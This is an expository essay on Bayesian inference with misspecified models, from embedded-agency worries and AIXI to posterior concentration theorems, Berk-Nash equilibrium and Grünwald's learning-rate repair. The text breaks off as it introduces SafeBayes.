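# Bayesian inference when every model is wrong: what statisticians have shown, and whether it rescues Bayesian foundations for agents

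## The worry that the truth is not in the prior

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each, called the prior, and revises those probabilities as observations come in. Many statisticians work this way, and many philosophers and computer scientists treat it as the standard of ideal reasoning. Most of the theorems used to justify it assume that one of the hypotheses on the list is true. Statisticians often use models they know are false, such as one in which wages follow a straight line plus bell-shaped noise, and they have studied the consequences for decades. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that seeks a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning agents, argue that an agent living inside the world it reasons about cannot satisfy the theorems' assumption even in principle. Some of them conclude that Bayesianism is the wrong theory of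 ideal agents.

### Updating, forecasting and scoring

Suppose a forecaster moves to a new town and considers two hypotheses. Under "wet", rain falls each day with probability 0.8, and under "dry" with probability 0.4, independently from day to day. She gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observed weather under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If it rains on the first day, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "wet" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for "dry", which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. These updated probabilities are the posterior.

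She forecasts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions using their current weights. This average, the predictive mixture, gives a 0.6 chance of rain on the first day and 2/3 on the second.

Log loss measures how good such a forecast was. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Logarithms here are base 2, so the loss is in bits. The loss is one bit for a forecast of 1/2 whatever happens, zero for full confidence in the right outcome, and 0.74 bits for the 0.6 forecast of rain on a rainy day.

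Now suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6 every day. Compared with forecasting 0.6, always forecasting 0.4 adds an average of 0.12 bits a day to the log loss, and always forecasting 0.8 adds 0.15 bits. This expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. By this measure "dry" is slightly closer to the truth than "wet", although both are off by 0.2.

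In that town the forecaster's prior is misspecified, because it gives no probability to the process that generates the data. The opposite condition, realizability, holds when the prior gives the true process some positive probability, however small. Game theorists call this a grain of truth.

### An agent cannot fit inside its own head

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the worry in *Embedded Agency* (2019) through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game and can hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy plays real life, so she is part of the world she is trying to understand and much smaller than it. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even "a single valid hypothesis for the way the world works", so it is unclear what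 she would have left after ruling worlds out.

*Embedded World-Models*, a companion essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, goes further into the reasons for this worry. A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent. Self-reference makes things worse. If the builders of an unfinished road look at a map of it and build so as to prove the map wrong, no amount of memory will help the mapmaker get it right.

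A short description can specify a very large world, and Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions. But Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis assigns to each observation. An agent that cannot work out the consequences of the true physics cannot compute that probability for the true hypothesis, so it cannot use the hypothesis as Bayesianism requires.

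Vanessa Kosoy put the complaint more sharply in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. (With Alex Appel, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, in which hypotheses are sets of probability distributions.) An agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent. Bayesian agents therefore have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The belief is false, but they hold it with probability one. Evidence cannot correct it, because Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero.

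Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses the term "irreflexivity" for the underlying limit that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. An environment that contains the agent is more complex than the agent, so it falls outside the prior. Gelb applies the same reasoning to agents that model one another. If a predictor called Omega can model Bob perfectly, then Bob cannot model Omega perfectly, because his model of Omega would contain a perfect model of himself.

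Unlimited computing power does not remove the difficulty. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent that has a prior over all programs that might be generating its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to be among them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore outside the first one's hypothesis class, and any analysis that assumes realizability no longer applies.

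### What survives: bounded loss

One guarantee for Bayesian reasoning holds even when the prior is misspecified, for any data, whatever their source, and it takes two lines to prove. Kosoy's statement in the interview that a misspecified prior leaves no guarantees, apart from some results for worlds that settle into a stable statistical pattern, is therefore too strong.

Write π(h) for the prior probability of hypothesis h, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of observations x. The mixture gives that sequence the probability

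m(x) = Σ π(h) · h(x), summing over all hypotheses.

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term: m(x) ≥ π(h) · h(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log m(x) ≤ −log h(x) − log π(h).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, because the day-by-day forecasts multiply to the probability of the whole sequence and logarithms turn the product into a sum. So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of every h on the list by at most −log π(h), however long the sequence runs. If h has a prior of 1/1000, the excess is at most about 10 bits, the same as a forecaster's loss on ten tosses of a fair coin.

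In the rainy town, after two days of rain, the mixture's total loss is 1.32 bits and the total loss for "wet" is 0.64 bits. The difference of 0.68 bits is below the one-bit limit for a prior of 1/2.

Demski and Garrabrant read this as a rule for trusting experts, where each hypothesis is an expert and its posterior probability is how much you trust it. Even if no expert is right, your trust in an expert grows whenever it forecasts better than you do, and you end up copying it before your loss exceeds its loss by more than −log π(h).

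If one of them is right, the true process can take the place of h in the bound. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that the mixture's total expected extra loss compared with the truth is then finite, even over an infinite future, so its forecasts must converge to the true probabilities. The data need not be independent or follow any stable pattern.

The bound is also why Demski and Garrabrant deny that AIXI has to assume a computable world. AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, which is the distribution of a universal computer's output when coin flips supply its program. This prior gives positive weight to every computable way of forecasting, so whatever the world is like, AIXI's forecasts lose at most a constant more than those of any algorithm one could run instead. On their reading, AIXI "assumes all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world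 is". Hutter proved a version of this for uncomputable processes, showing that the Solomonoff mixture does as well as any computable Bayesian mixture, up to a constant that depends on the length of the program needed to compute the other mixture.

For forecasting, this is a good answer to the charge of dogmatism. Although the prior gives complicated worlds zero probability, the mixture predicts hardly worse than any forecaster on the list. But the list may be poor. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, "dry" loses 0.12 bits a day more than the truth, or about 430 bits in ten years, and the bound allows the mixture to do about as badly. Learning makes the forecaster's predictions worse here, because her first forecast of 0.6 was exactly right and the evidence will slowly shift her weight onto "dry" until she forecasts 0.4.

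AIXI avoids a poor list of hypotheses by including every program, which requires it to be far bigger than any world it is supposed to learn about. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI therefore explains rationality only for agents that, like Alexei, are bigger than their environment. They do not mind that nobody can run it.

### Six things a rescue would have to supply

People want more from a theory of rational belief than low forecasting loss. Demski and Garrabrant list five other things that can fail without realizability, and add that the known results about AIXI's actions need it too. Anyone who wants to keep Bayesian foundations for embedded agents therefore has six demands to meet.

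1. The posterior should settle down. When every hypothesis is false, it can oscillate forever.
2. Probabilities should be calibrated, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.
3. Estimates of simple statistics, such as the mean of some quantity, should be near the true values. They can be arbitrarily bad.
4. Estimates of latent variables, the quantities that the agent never observes directly, should be sound.
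5. The agent should identify the right causal structure.
6. The agent should act well, with some proof that it does.

Realizability alone does not guarantee all of these. Two hypotheses can give every observation the same probability and still differ about latent variables or about what causes what. Their log losses are then identical, so no amount of data will separate them, even if one of them is true. A fair test of a rescue is whether it does about as well as a prior that contains the truth, and even that prior may not do very well on latent variables and causes.

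The demand about action is the hardest to meet. The loss bound compares two forecasters on the same data, but an agent's actions change which data arrive, and the agent never learns what would have happened if it had followed another hypothesis. Hutter proved that decisions based on the mixture lose little compared with decisions based on the truth. However, his *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* assumes that the truth is in the class, that losses are bounded, and that decisions do not influence the environment. Because of the last assumption, the result does not cover most of what one would call acting.

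For agents that do influence their environment, Demski and Garrabrant find two positive results. AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the world is a draw from the Solomonoff prior, which is nearly the definition of AIXI. A variant that uses Thompson sampling does well in the long run in any environment that behaves like a program with access to random numbers. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike (2016) proved that Thompson sampling has this long-run property in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class.

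Leike also found that AIXI can do badly even when the assumption holds. Some priors lock it into a bad policy for as long as that policy brings in some reward. Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, so Pareto optimality can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. He concluded that AIXI has no known nontrivial optimality result that is independent of the choice of prior.

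*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a concrete example of what can go wrong when an agent treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. In the example, every even bit of a string copies the odd bit before it. Although this rule is simple, the Solomonoff mixture can keep failing to predict the even bits with confidence if an adversary picks the odd ones. This is compatible with the loss bound, which covers only the total loss over the whole string. The mixture's probabilities add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output, but rescaling them fixes the failure for deterministic rules. Whether rescaling also works for random rules is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter are pessimistic. They also don't know whether a real agent of this kind would ever choose the adversarial bits.

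A reflective oracle can also restore realizability. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and it answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Agents with access to one can belong to their own hypothesis class. Leike used this to build a class that contains all computable policies and the best policies of Bayesians who reason over that same class, and showed that Thompson samplers in it learn to play close to a game-theoretic equilibrium with one another. This solves the problem of self-reference but not that of Emmy's smallness, since the agents still need unlimited computing power.

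### Whether the truth has to be on the list

A commenter under Gelb's post doubted that irreflexivity matters much for learning. Suppose a hidden rule assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group with no joins. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number in general. But a learner who may choose the network can ask about one in which every point is joined to every other. The answer is the total number of points under the first rule and 1 under the second, so a single question identifies the true rule even though the learner could never simulate it. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the hypothesis class as a whole, not on how complex its members are.

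The reply under Gelb's post conceded the point but called it mostly immaterial. It argued that, outside contrived examples, it is very implausible that anybody could find a class that people can write down in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof, but the example does little to weaken it. The lucky learner in the example now knows the rule for certain but still cannot work out the number for the next large network, and Bayes' rule requires such forecasts.

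A more ambitious defence came up in the discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, an Alignment Forum post about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. The post's author argued that an agent is competent to the extent that its model of the world is close to the truth, where close means a KL divergence of the same order as that of a typical human's model. The author reasoned that because Bayesian reasoning with a large enough model class converges to the truth, any competent agent will roughly resemble the ideal Bayesian, so studying the ideal is a good way to find out how real systems might fail. The main critic in the thread, a graduate student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, disliked dividing agents into goals, world-model and planning. The critic granted that Bayesian reasoning does not account properly for embeddedness,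 but doubted that this "would make much of a difference here".

The claim about convergence is circular, since the author goes on to describe the ideal as a Bayesian whose model class includes the truth. The standard of closeness is the better idea. Humans get by with false models, and an embedded agent might too. But this supports Bayesianism only if updating on a list of false models leads to one close to the truth, and a small KL divergence is enough for calibration, estimation and action. Nobody in the thread argued for either condition.

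## When the posterior settles on the closest model

If every hypothesis is false, the posterior still tends to concentrate on the closest model, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as long as the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Berk (1966) proved an early version of this result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. He showed that the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier, and that this set may contain more than one point.

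The posterior settles on the closest model because of the law of large numbers. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by their total log loss, and over many independent observations the average loss of each hypothesis approaches its expected value. In a modern version of the result, from Esponda and Pouzo's *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), the weight on hypotheses whose KL divergence exceeds the minimum by at least ρ bits shrinks roughly like 2^(−ρt) after t observations.

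In the rainy town, "dry" gains an average of only 0.034 bits a day over "wet". A rainy day moves the odds one bit towards "wet" and a dry day moves them 1.6 bits towards "dry", so chance outweighs that advantage for a long time. After ten years, "wet" still has about a one in twenty chance of being ahead.

### Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem

Berk's result applies to models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended it to much larger classes of models, such as all curves of a certain kind, and showed how fast the posterior concentrates.

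Let P0 be the true distribution, P* the closest model, Π the prior and d a measure of distance between models. The observations X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from P0. The theorem concerns a radius εₙ that shrinks to zero as n grows, but slowly enough that nεₙ² goes to infinity. The theorem has two conditions, apart from technical requirements that certain averages be finite.

- **Prior mass.** The prior gives the near neighbours of P* a probability of at least exp(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L. A near neighbour is a model whose extra log loss compared with P* has a mean of at most εₙ² and a mean square of at most εₙ².
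- **Entropy.** For every ε above εₙ, at most exp(nεₙ²) sets of a special kind are enough to cover all the models whose distance from P* lies between ε and 2ε.

Then, for every sufficiently large constant M,

Π(d(P, P*) ≥ Mεₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 0.

Nearly all the posterior probability ends up within a distance of order εₙ from the closest model. The prior mass condition ensures that the prior gives enough probability to P* and its neighbours for the posterior to concentrate there. The entropy condition limits the complexity of the class, because if there are too many bad models, some will fit the data by chance. For models with finitely many well-behaved parameters, a variant of the theorem gives a radius of order 1/√n, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data.

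The special sets are needed because the usual proof fails when the model is wrong. Let p and p* be the probabilities that a rival model and P* give to an observation. If P* is the truth, the square root of p/p* averages less than one for every rival. Over n independent observations, that average is raised to the nth power, so the evidence for the rival shrinks exponentially. In the rainy town, with "dry" as P* and "wet" as the rival, the ratio is 2 on a rainy day and 1/3 on a dry one. Since it rains on 60% of days, the square root averages 1.08, and its nth power grows with n.

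Kleijn and van der Vaart avoid this problem by raising the ratio to a smaller power α. With α = 0.03 the average is 0.9996, and its powers shrink, though very slowly. A suitable α exists for a single rival because, when α is small, the average is about one minus α times the rival's excess KL divergence.

The proof must also handle groups of rivals, whose joint weight depends on an average of their likelihoods. An average of bad models can be better than any of its members. For instance, an equal mix of "wet" and "dry" gives the true 0.6 chance of rain. So Kleijn and van der Vaart cover the rivals with convex sets, which contain every average of their members, and require that for each such average p, there is an α for which the average of (p/p*)^α is at most exp(−ε²/4). The covering number in the entropy condition counts these sets. If the model class is itself convex, an ordinary count of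 small balls is enough.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a simpler proof that the posterior weight of such a convex set goes to zero. They also construct examples in which the prior puts plenty of mass near P* in KL divergence but the posterior still fails to concentrate there, so some condition beyond prior mass is needed to guarantee concentration.

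### A wrong noise model can be harmless

In regression, the theorem implies that the posterior can settle on the right curve even when the model of the noise is wrong. Suppose that Y = f0(X) + noise, and that a statistician puts a prior on the curve f and assumes that the noise has a normal distribution with variance 1. The noise actually has some other distribution, so every model in the class is false. Under the assumed normal distribution, the log loss of f is half its squared error plus a constant (with natural logarithms). If the true noise averages zero, the expected loss of f exceeds that of f0 by half the average of (f(X) − f0(X))². The closest model therefore has the curve f0, and the posterior settles on it.

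Kleijn and van der Vaart prove this for bounded curves and for noise that is independent of X and rarely takes extreme values. A statistician who assumes Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, doesn't need the condition on extreme values, but the noise must have median zero instead of mean zero. If the class of curves is convex but doesn't contain the true curve, the posterior under the Gaussian model settles on the curve in the class with the smallest mean squared distance from the true one.

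This is close to the best case under misspecification. It works because the KL divergence happens to measure the error the statistician cares about. It also matters a great deal that the noise is independent of X, because in the regression failure described in the next section, the noise is larger at some values of X than at others.

### Ties

Suppose that a coin is fair and that the only two hypotheses give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. They are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so only the excess of heads over tails matters. An excess of 10 heads, which is not unusual after 100 tosses, gives odds of about a million to one.

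The excess of heads over tails is a random walk without drift, so it keeps returning to zero and eventually passes every bound in both directions. The learner becomes almost certain that the probability of heads is 0.8, later becomes almost certain that it is 0.2, and keeps switching forever. She is also badly calibrated, since half the tosses come up heads whatever she forecasts. Esponda and Pouzo give the same example with 0.25 and 0.75 and trace it to Berk.

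Kleijn and van der Vaart prove only that the posterior concentrates on the set of closest models when several models tie for closest. In their example, which they call "somewhat artificial", the true mean is 0 and the class allows only means of at least 1 or at most −1. A near-tie doesn't require the coincidence that an exact tie does, and it looks much the same for a long time, as the rainy town shows.

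### Intervals of the wrong width

Even when there is a single closest model, the posterior can overstate or understate the uncertainty. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. When a model with a few parameters is true, such intervals cover the true parameter in about 95% of large samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that under a false model the intervals have the right centre but generally the wrong width.

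For a single parameter, let V be the curvature of the expected log loss at its minimum, and let D be the variance of the slope of the log loss there. With n observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), while the variance of the best estimate across samples is about D/(nV²). The two variances match when D = V, which holds if the model is true but usually fails otherwise.

In their example, the statistician fits a bell curve with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n. If the data have variance 4, the standard deviation of the sample mean is 2/√n, so the interval extends only 0.98 standard deviations to each side and covers the true mean about 67% of the time. If the true variance were 1/4, it would cover the mean almost always. More data do not correct the coverage, because the interval and the error in the sample mean shrink at the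 same rate.

### Whether the closest model is the one you want

The closest model may also be a poor target. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that log loss goes to infinity as the probability the model assigns to an observation goes to zero. A few outliers can therefore move the closest model a long way, and removing one of them or slightly changing the model's tails can produce very different estimates.

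Economists have a related worry about pseudo-true values, the parameters of best-fitting false models. They usually want to know a real quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, and the pseudo-true value may be something else. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong would still base decisions on the pseudo-true value. They remove sampling error by assuming that the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly. The model implies more linear equations than it takes to determine the unknown quantity. If the model is wrong, there may be no value that satisfies them all, and the pseudo-true value is the one that minimises a weighted sum of squared violations. (This sum plays the role that KL divergence plays in Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem.)

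Suppose a government wants to set a subsidy equal to a treatment's average effect. The model implies that two natural experiments should give the same answer, but with unlimited data one gives 2 and the other gives 6. With equal weights, the pseudo-true value is 4. How far the real effect may be from 4 depends on the government's prior about the errors of the two experiments. If that prior is a bell curve with a tiny variance, the posterior for the effect concentrates on 4, even though the errors are plainly not tiny.

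Andrews and colleagues prove that the posterior settles on the closest model for a class of thin-tailed priors as their scale shrinks to zero. They also show that this result fails if the prior is mixed with any fixed prior that allows errors of every size, even one with a weight of one in a million. As the main prior's scale shrinks, the posterior approaches the one that the added prior would have produced alone, because the data refute the assumption of tiny errors. Heavy-tailed priors don't produce concentration either, however small their scale.

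So the government may treat 4 as the known effect only if it is sure that the model's errors are about as small as the data permit. Otherwise its decision should also depend on what it believed about the effect beforehand and on the costs of setting the subsidy too high or too low. Andrews and colleagues offer an interval centred on the pseudo-true value that gets wider as the equations disagree more. It has the right coverage on average under every prior in their class, and the class requires, among other things, that the errors average zero. With answers of 2 and 6, the 95% interval runs from about −21 to 29.

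This result gives reason to doubt that an agent with a false model will learn the right latent quantities or causal effects, because the government still knows very little even with unlimited data.

### Data with a pattern

All these results on concentration assume independent draws, which is often unrealistic for weather, markets and other agents. Statisticians have extended some of the results to dependent data, but the data must still settle into stable long-run behaviour. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses two coin sequences to show why this requirement matters. In both, the learner assumes that the tosses are independent and starts with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

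If heads and tails strictly alternate, her forecast for heads converges to 1/2. No fixed bias does better, and she is well calibrated in the long run. But her log loss is about one bit per toss, even though the alternation makes every toss after the first predictable.

The other sequence starts with one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. After seven tosses, five of them heads, her forecast for heads is 2/3, but the next eight tosses are tails. After those eight tails her forecast is 6/17, about 0.35, but the next sixteen tosses are heads. Her forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

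The posterior shows little uncertainty even as its peak moves. After 1,023 tosses it is concentrated near 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Another 1,024 tosses, all heads, move the narrow peak to near 2/3, more than twenty of those standard deviations away. The share of heads never converges, so there is no fixed closest model.

The bound on her loss still holds, so after n tosses her total loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is 10 bits after 1,023 tosses. But by then the best fixed bias has lost about 0.92 bits per toss, while a forecaster who always gave 90% to a repeat of the previous toss would have lost less than 0.2 bits per toss.

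### When the learner's actions shape the data

An agent can cause such swings through its own actions. Nyarko (1991) showed this in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* for a monopolist who does not know the demand for a product. In a simplified version, a seller charges either $1 or $2 and considers two hypotheses about average daily sales. Actual sales follow a bell curve around the average, with variance 1.

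| | Sales at $1 | Sales at $2 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flat" | 10 | 8 | $2 |
| "Steep" | 6 | 2 | $1 |
| Truth | 10 | 2 | $1 |

While she charges $1, she sells about 10 a day, which fits "flat", so she raises the price. At $2 she sells about 2 a day, which fits "steep", so she lowers it again. If she always picks the price with the higher expected revenue for that day, she never stops switching. In the long run she charges $1 on nine days out of thirteen and earns about $8.15 a day, when she could earn $10 by always charging $1. The loss bound holds throughout but doesn't prevent this.

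Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, showed where such learners can end up. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given her belief, and she puts all her probability on the models closest to the truth, given the data her own behaviour generates. They proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The seller's only equilibrium is the nine-to-four mixture of prices, at which the two hypotheses fit equally well and a probability of 1/4 for "flat" leaves her indifferent between the prices. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs converge in a different setting, so cycles are not inevitable.

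Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) narrowed the possibilities further in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, showing that an agent can settle on an action for good only if that action is a best response to each of the closest models, given the data the action produces. Roughly, this is because the posterior can keep shifting among tied models forever, as it does with the fair coin, and if another action is best under one of them, the agent will eventually try it. If the action is the only best response to each of them, then for any probability below one, there are initial beliefs from which the agent settles on the action with at least that probability.

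An agent may still act badly after its posterior settles. Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?* (2023) gives the example of people who mistake a progressive tax for a flat-rate one. They work too much because they respond to their average tax rate instead of the higher rate on the last dollar they earn. If they are pure Bayesians whose prior leaves out the real tax schedule, they never correct the mistake.

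Adding models to the prior can lead to worse actions if the wider class still excludes the truth. Fudenberg and Lanzani found this in populations where a few people start to use a wider class of models that fits the existing data better. These people may, for instance, correct one false assumption but keep another, and so overshoot. This counts against the proposal on the Alignment Forum to measure an agent's competence by the KL divergence of its model from the truth, since an agent can reduce that divergence on the data it has and get a lower payoff as a result.

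## When the posterior goes wrong, and the learning-rate repair

The convergence theorem establishes where the posterior ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Before then, the posterior can for a long time put its weight on models much worse than the closest one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this in linear regression, one of the most widely used tools in statistics, and proposed a repair.

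### Easy points that spoil the fit

In their main experiment, a statistician predicts a quantity Y from up to 50 covariates, which are other quantities that might carry information about Y. Only the first four matter. At an ordinary data point, the covariates are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and

Y = 0.1 · (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and variance 1/20. But a fair coin decides whether each point is ordinary or "easy". At an easy point, Y and all the covariates are exactly zero.

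The statistician averages over 51 models, which use the first 0, 1, 2, …, 50 covariates. All of them are false because they assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The closest model uses four covariates, with the correct coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and zero. Its predictions of Y have the smallest possible squared error, and its noise variance correctly gives the size of that error. The prior gives this model ample weight, about 3%.

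Over 30 runs, the posterior nevertheless favoured models with far too many covariates. Until about 100 data points, the squared error of its predictions was roughly three times that of the closest model. The predictions were also overconfident, with larger errors than the posterior implied. In a comparison without easy points, where the noise variance was 1/40 everywhere, ordinary Bayes did very well on every measure.

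The posterior eventually recovered. When Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 covariates instead of 50, recovery took much longer, even though the extra covariates were unrelated to Y. In the comparison without easy points, the extra covariates made almost no difference. These results suggest that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many covariates, but a simulation cannot prove it.

In a simpler version, the true curve is flat and the statistician fits polynomials to 100 points. Her fitted curve swings up and down. If she throws away the roughly fifty easy points, which lie exactly on the true curve, the fit becomes good.

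### How bad models make a good forecast

The predictive mixture has a low log loss throughout. In 1998 Andrew Barron proved a version of the loss bound that covers models with continuous parameters. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the prior puts enough weight near the closest model, the mixture's expected log loss per observation exceeds the closest model's by an amount that shrinks to zero. In the regression experiment, the total excess after n points is at most about 3 log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is about 20 bits plus the constant for 100 points.

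The posterior still need not be near the closest model, because an average of bad models can forecast better than the best single model, as the equal mix of "wet" and "dry" does in the rainy town. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some average of the models is closer to the truth than any single model, and "benign" otherwise. A convex class contains every average of its models, so its misspecification is always benign. The regression models do not form a convex class, because an average of two bell curves with different centres can have two humps, and every forecast in the class has only one.

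At an easy point, all the covariates are zero, so the fitted models make nearly the same prediction for Y even if their coefficients differ greatly. At ordinary points their predictions differ, so their average is a wider forecast there than at easy points. This imitates the uneven noise, which no single model in the class can do. Halving the standard deviation of a forecast centred on the right value doubles the probability density there, which saves one bit at every easy point. Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, shows that the mixture loses less at ordinary points, where its centre is wrong, than it gains at easy ones.

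Low log loss does not guarantee low squared error here. Among single regression models with the same noise variance, a model with lower log loss also has lower squared error, but this does not hold for mixtures of them. Someone who only wants low log loss, for instance to compress data, can keep using ordinary Bayes.

Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture beats the closest model on the actual data. In the run they plot, the mixture was ahead until about 100 data points. After about 90, its lead was at least 30 in natural logarithms, or 43 bits. A Bayesian who believes her own prior considers this almost impossible. Suppose some model h generates the data x, and take the ratio m(x)/h(x) of the mixture's probability to the true model's probability. Its expected value is at most one, because averaging weights each ratio by h(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves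 the sum of m(x) over all possible data. The probability that the ratio exceeds e³⁰ is therefore at most e⁻³⁰, which is less than one in ten trillion.

The statistician cannot measure this lead, because she doesn't know which model is closest. But she can compare the mixture's log loss with the average log loss of the individual models, weighted by the posterior. The average is never smaller, and the gap is large when models with substantial weight disagree about the next observation. Van Ommen proved that, under some conditions on the models and the prior, a Bayesian expects the total gap to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. With the fair coin and two hypotheses, the total gap grows roughly like √n. So a learner can get evidence that the truth is missing from her prior without knowing what the truth is. However, the theorem's conditions exclude the regression experiment.

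### Why the convergence theorem survives

The experiment does not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, which concerns the limit of large samples. With 50 or 100 covariates, the posterior does eventually concentrate on the closest model. With infinitely many covariates, the conditions of such theorems can fail. Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material shows that the infinite version of their model class violates the condition of a related 2013 theorem by De Blasi and Walker. This removes one guarantee of convergence but does not show that convergence fails.

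In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved that the posterior can also fail in classification, where the learner predicts a label for each case. The posterior can keep most of its weight on bad models forever, although the particular bad model keeps changing.

Van Ommen illustrates this with a coin and two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, then 0.8 is the closer hypothesis, but after 50 tosses there is about a one in ten chance that 0.2 fits the tosses at least as well. If 0.8 were exactly right, this would almost never happen. When a class contains many bad models, and each has a fair chance of fitting well by luck, there can always be one that fits the data better than the best model does. The proof of this failure uses a classification model that is much more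 artificial than linear regression. For linear regression, the evidence comes from simulations.

### Lowering the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior weight of h ∝ π(h) · h(x)^η.

This is the generalised posterior for log loss. With η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it always equals the prior. With η = 1/2, two identical observations move the learner as far as one ordinarily would.

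Lowering η looks like an arbitrary way to make the learner more cautious, but Grünwald and van Ommen show that it can turn a false model into a true one. Let p₀(z) be the true probability of a single observation z, p\*(z) its probability under the closest model, and h(z) its probability under any model h in the class. Replace each h by

q(z) = p₀(z) · (h(z) / p\*(z))^η.

For the closest model the ratio is one, so its replacement is exactly the truth. Suppose that, for every h, the values of q(z) add up to at most one. Then the replacements form an ordinary statistical model, with any missing probability assigned to an outcome that never occurs. If the learner applied Bayes' rule to this model, the factors p₀ and p\* would cancel when she rescaled, because they are the same for every h, leaving the prior times the likelihood to the power η. She therefore doesn't need to know p₀ or p\*, only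 a small enough η. The generalised posterior for the false model is thus the ordinary posterior for a model that contains the truth. Hypercompression cannot occur in the new model, because no average of its distributions can be closer to the truth than the true distribution it already contains.

The sum of q(z) is the average of (h/p\*)^η, the same kind of average that Kleijn and van der Vaart keep below one in their proof. In the rainy town, it stays below one for η up to about 0.06, so each day's weather can count for at most about a sixteenth of its usual weight. For any η below the critical value, concentration on the closest model requires enough prior mass near that model but no entropy condition. Lowering η slows learning, since the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/η.

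When two models tie, there may be no critical value above zero. For the fair coin with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, the average is (4^η + 4^(−η))/2, which is greater than one for every positive η. With η = 0.1, ten more heads than tails gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of about a million to one. Any fixed learning rate above zero only delays the learner's swings between the two hypotheses.

### SafeBayes

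The critical value of η depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald introduced SafeBayes in 2012 to choose η from the data.

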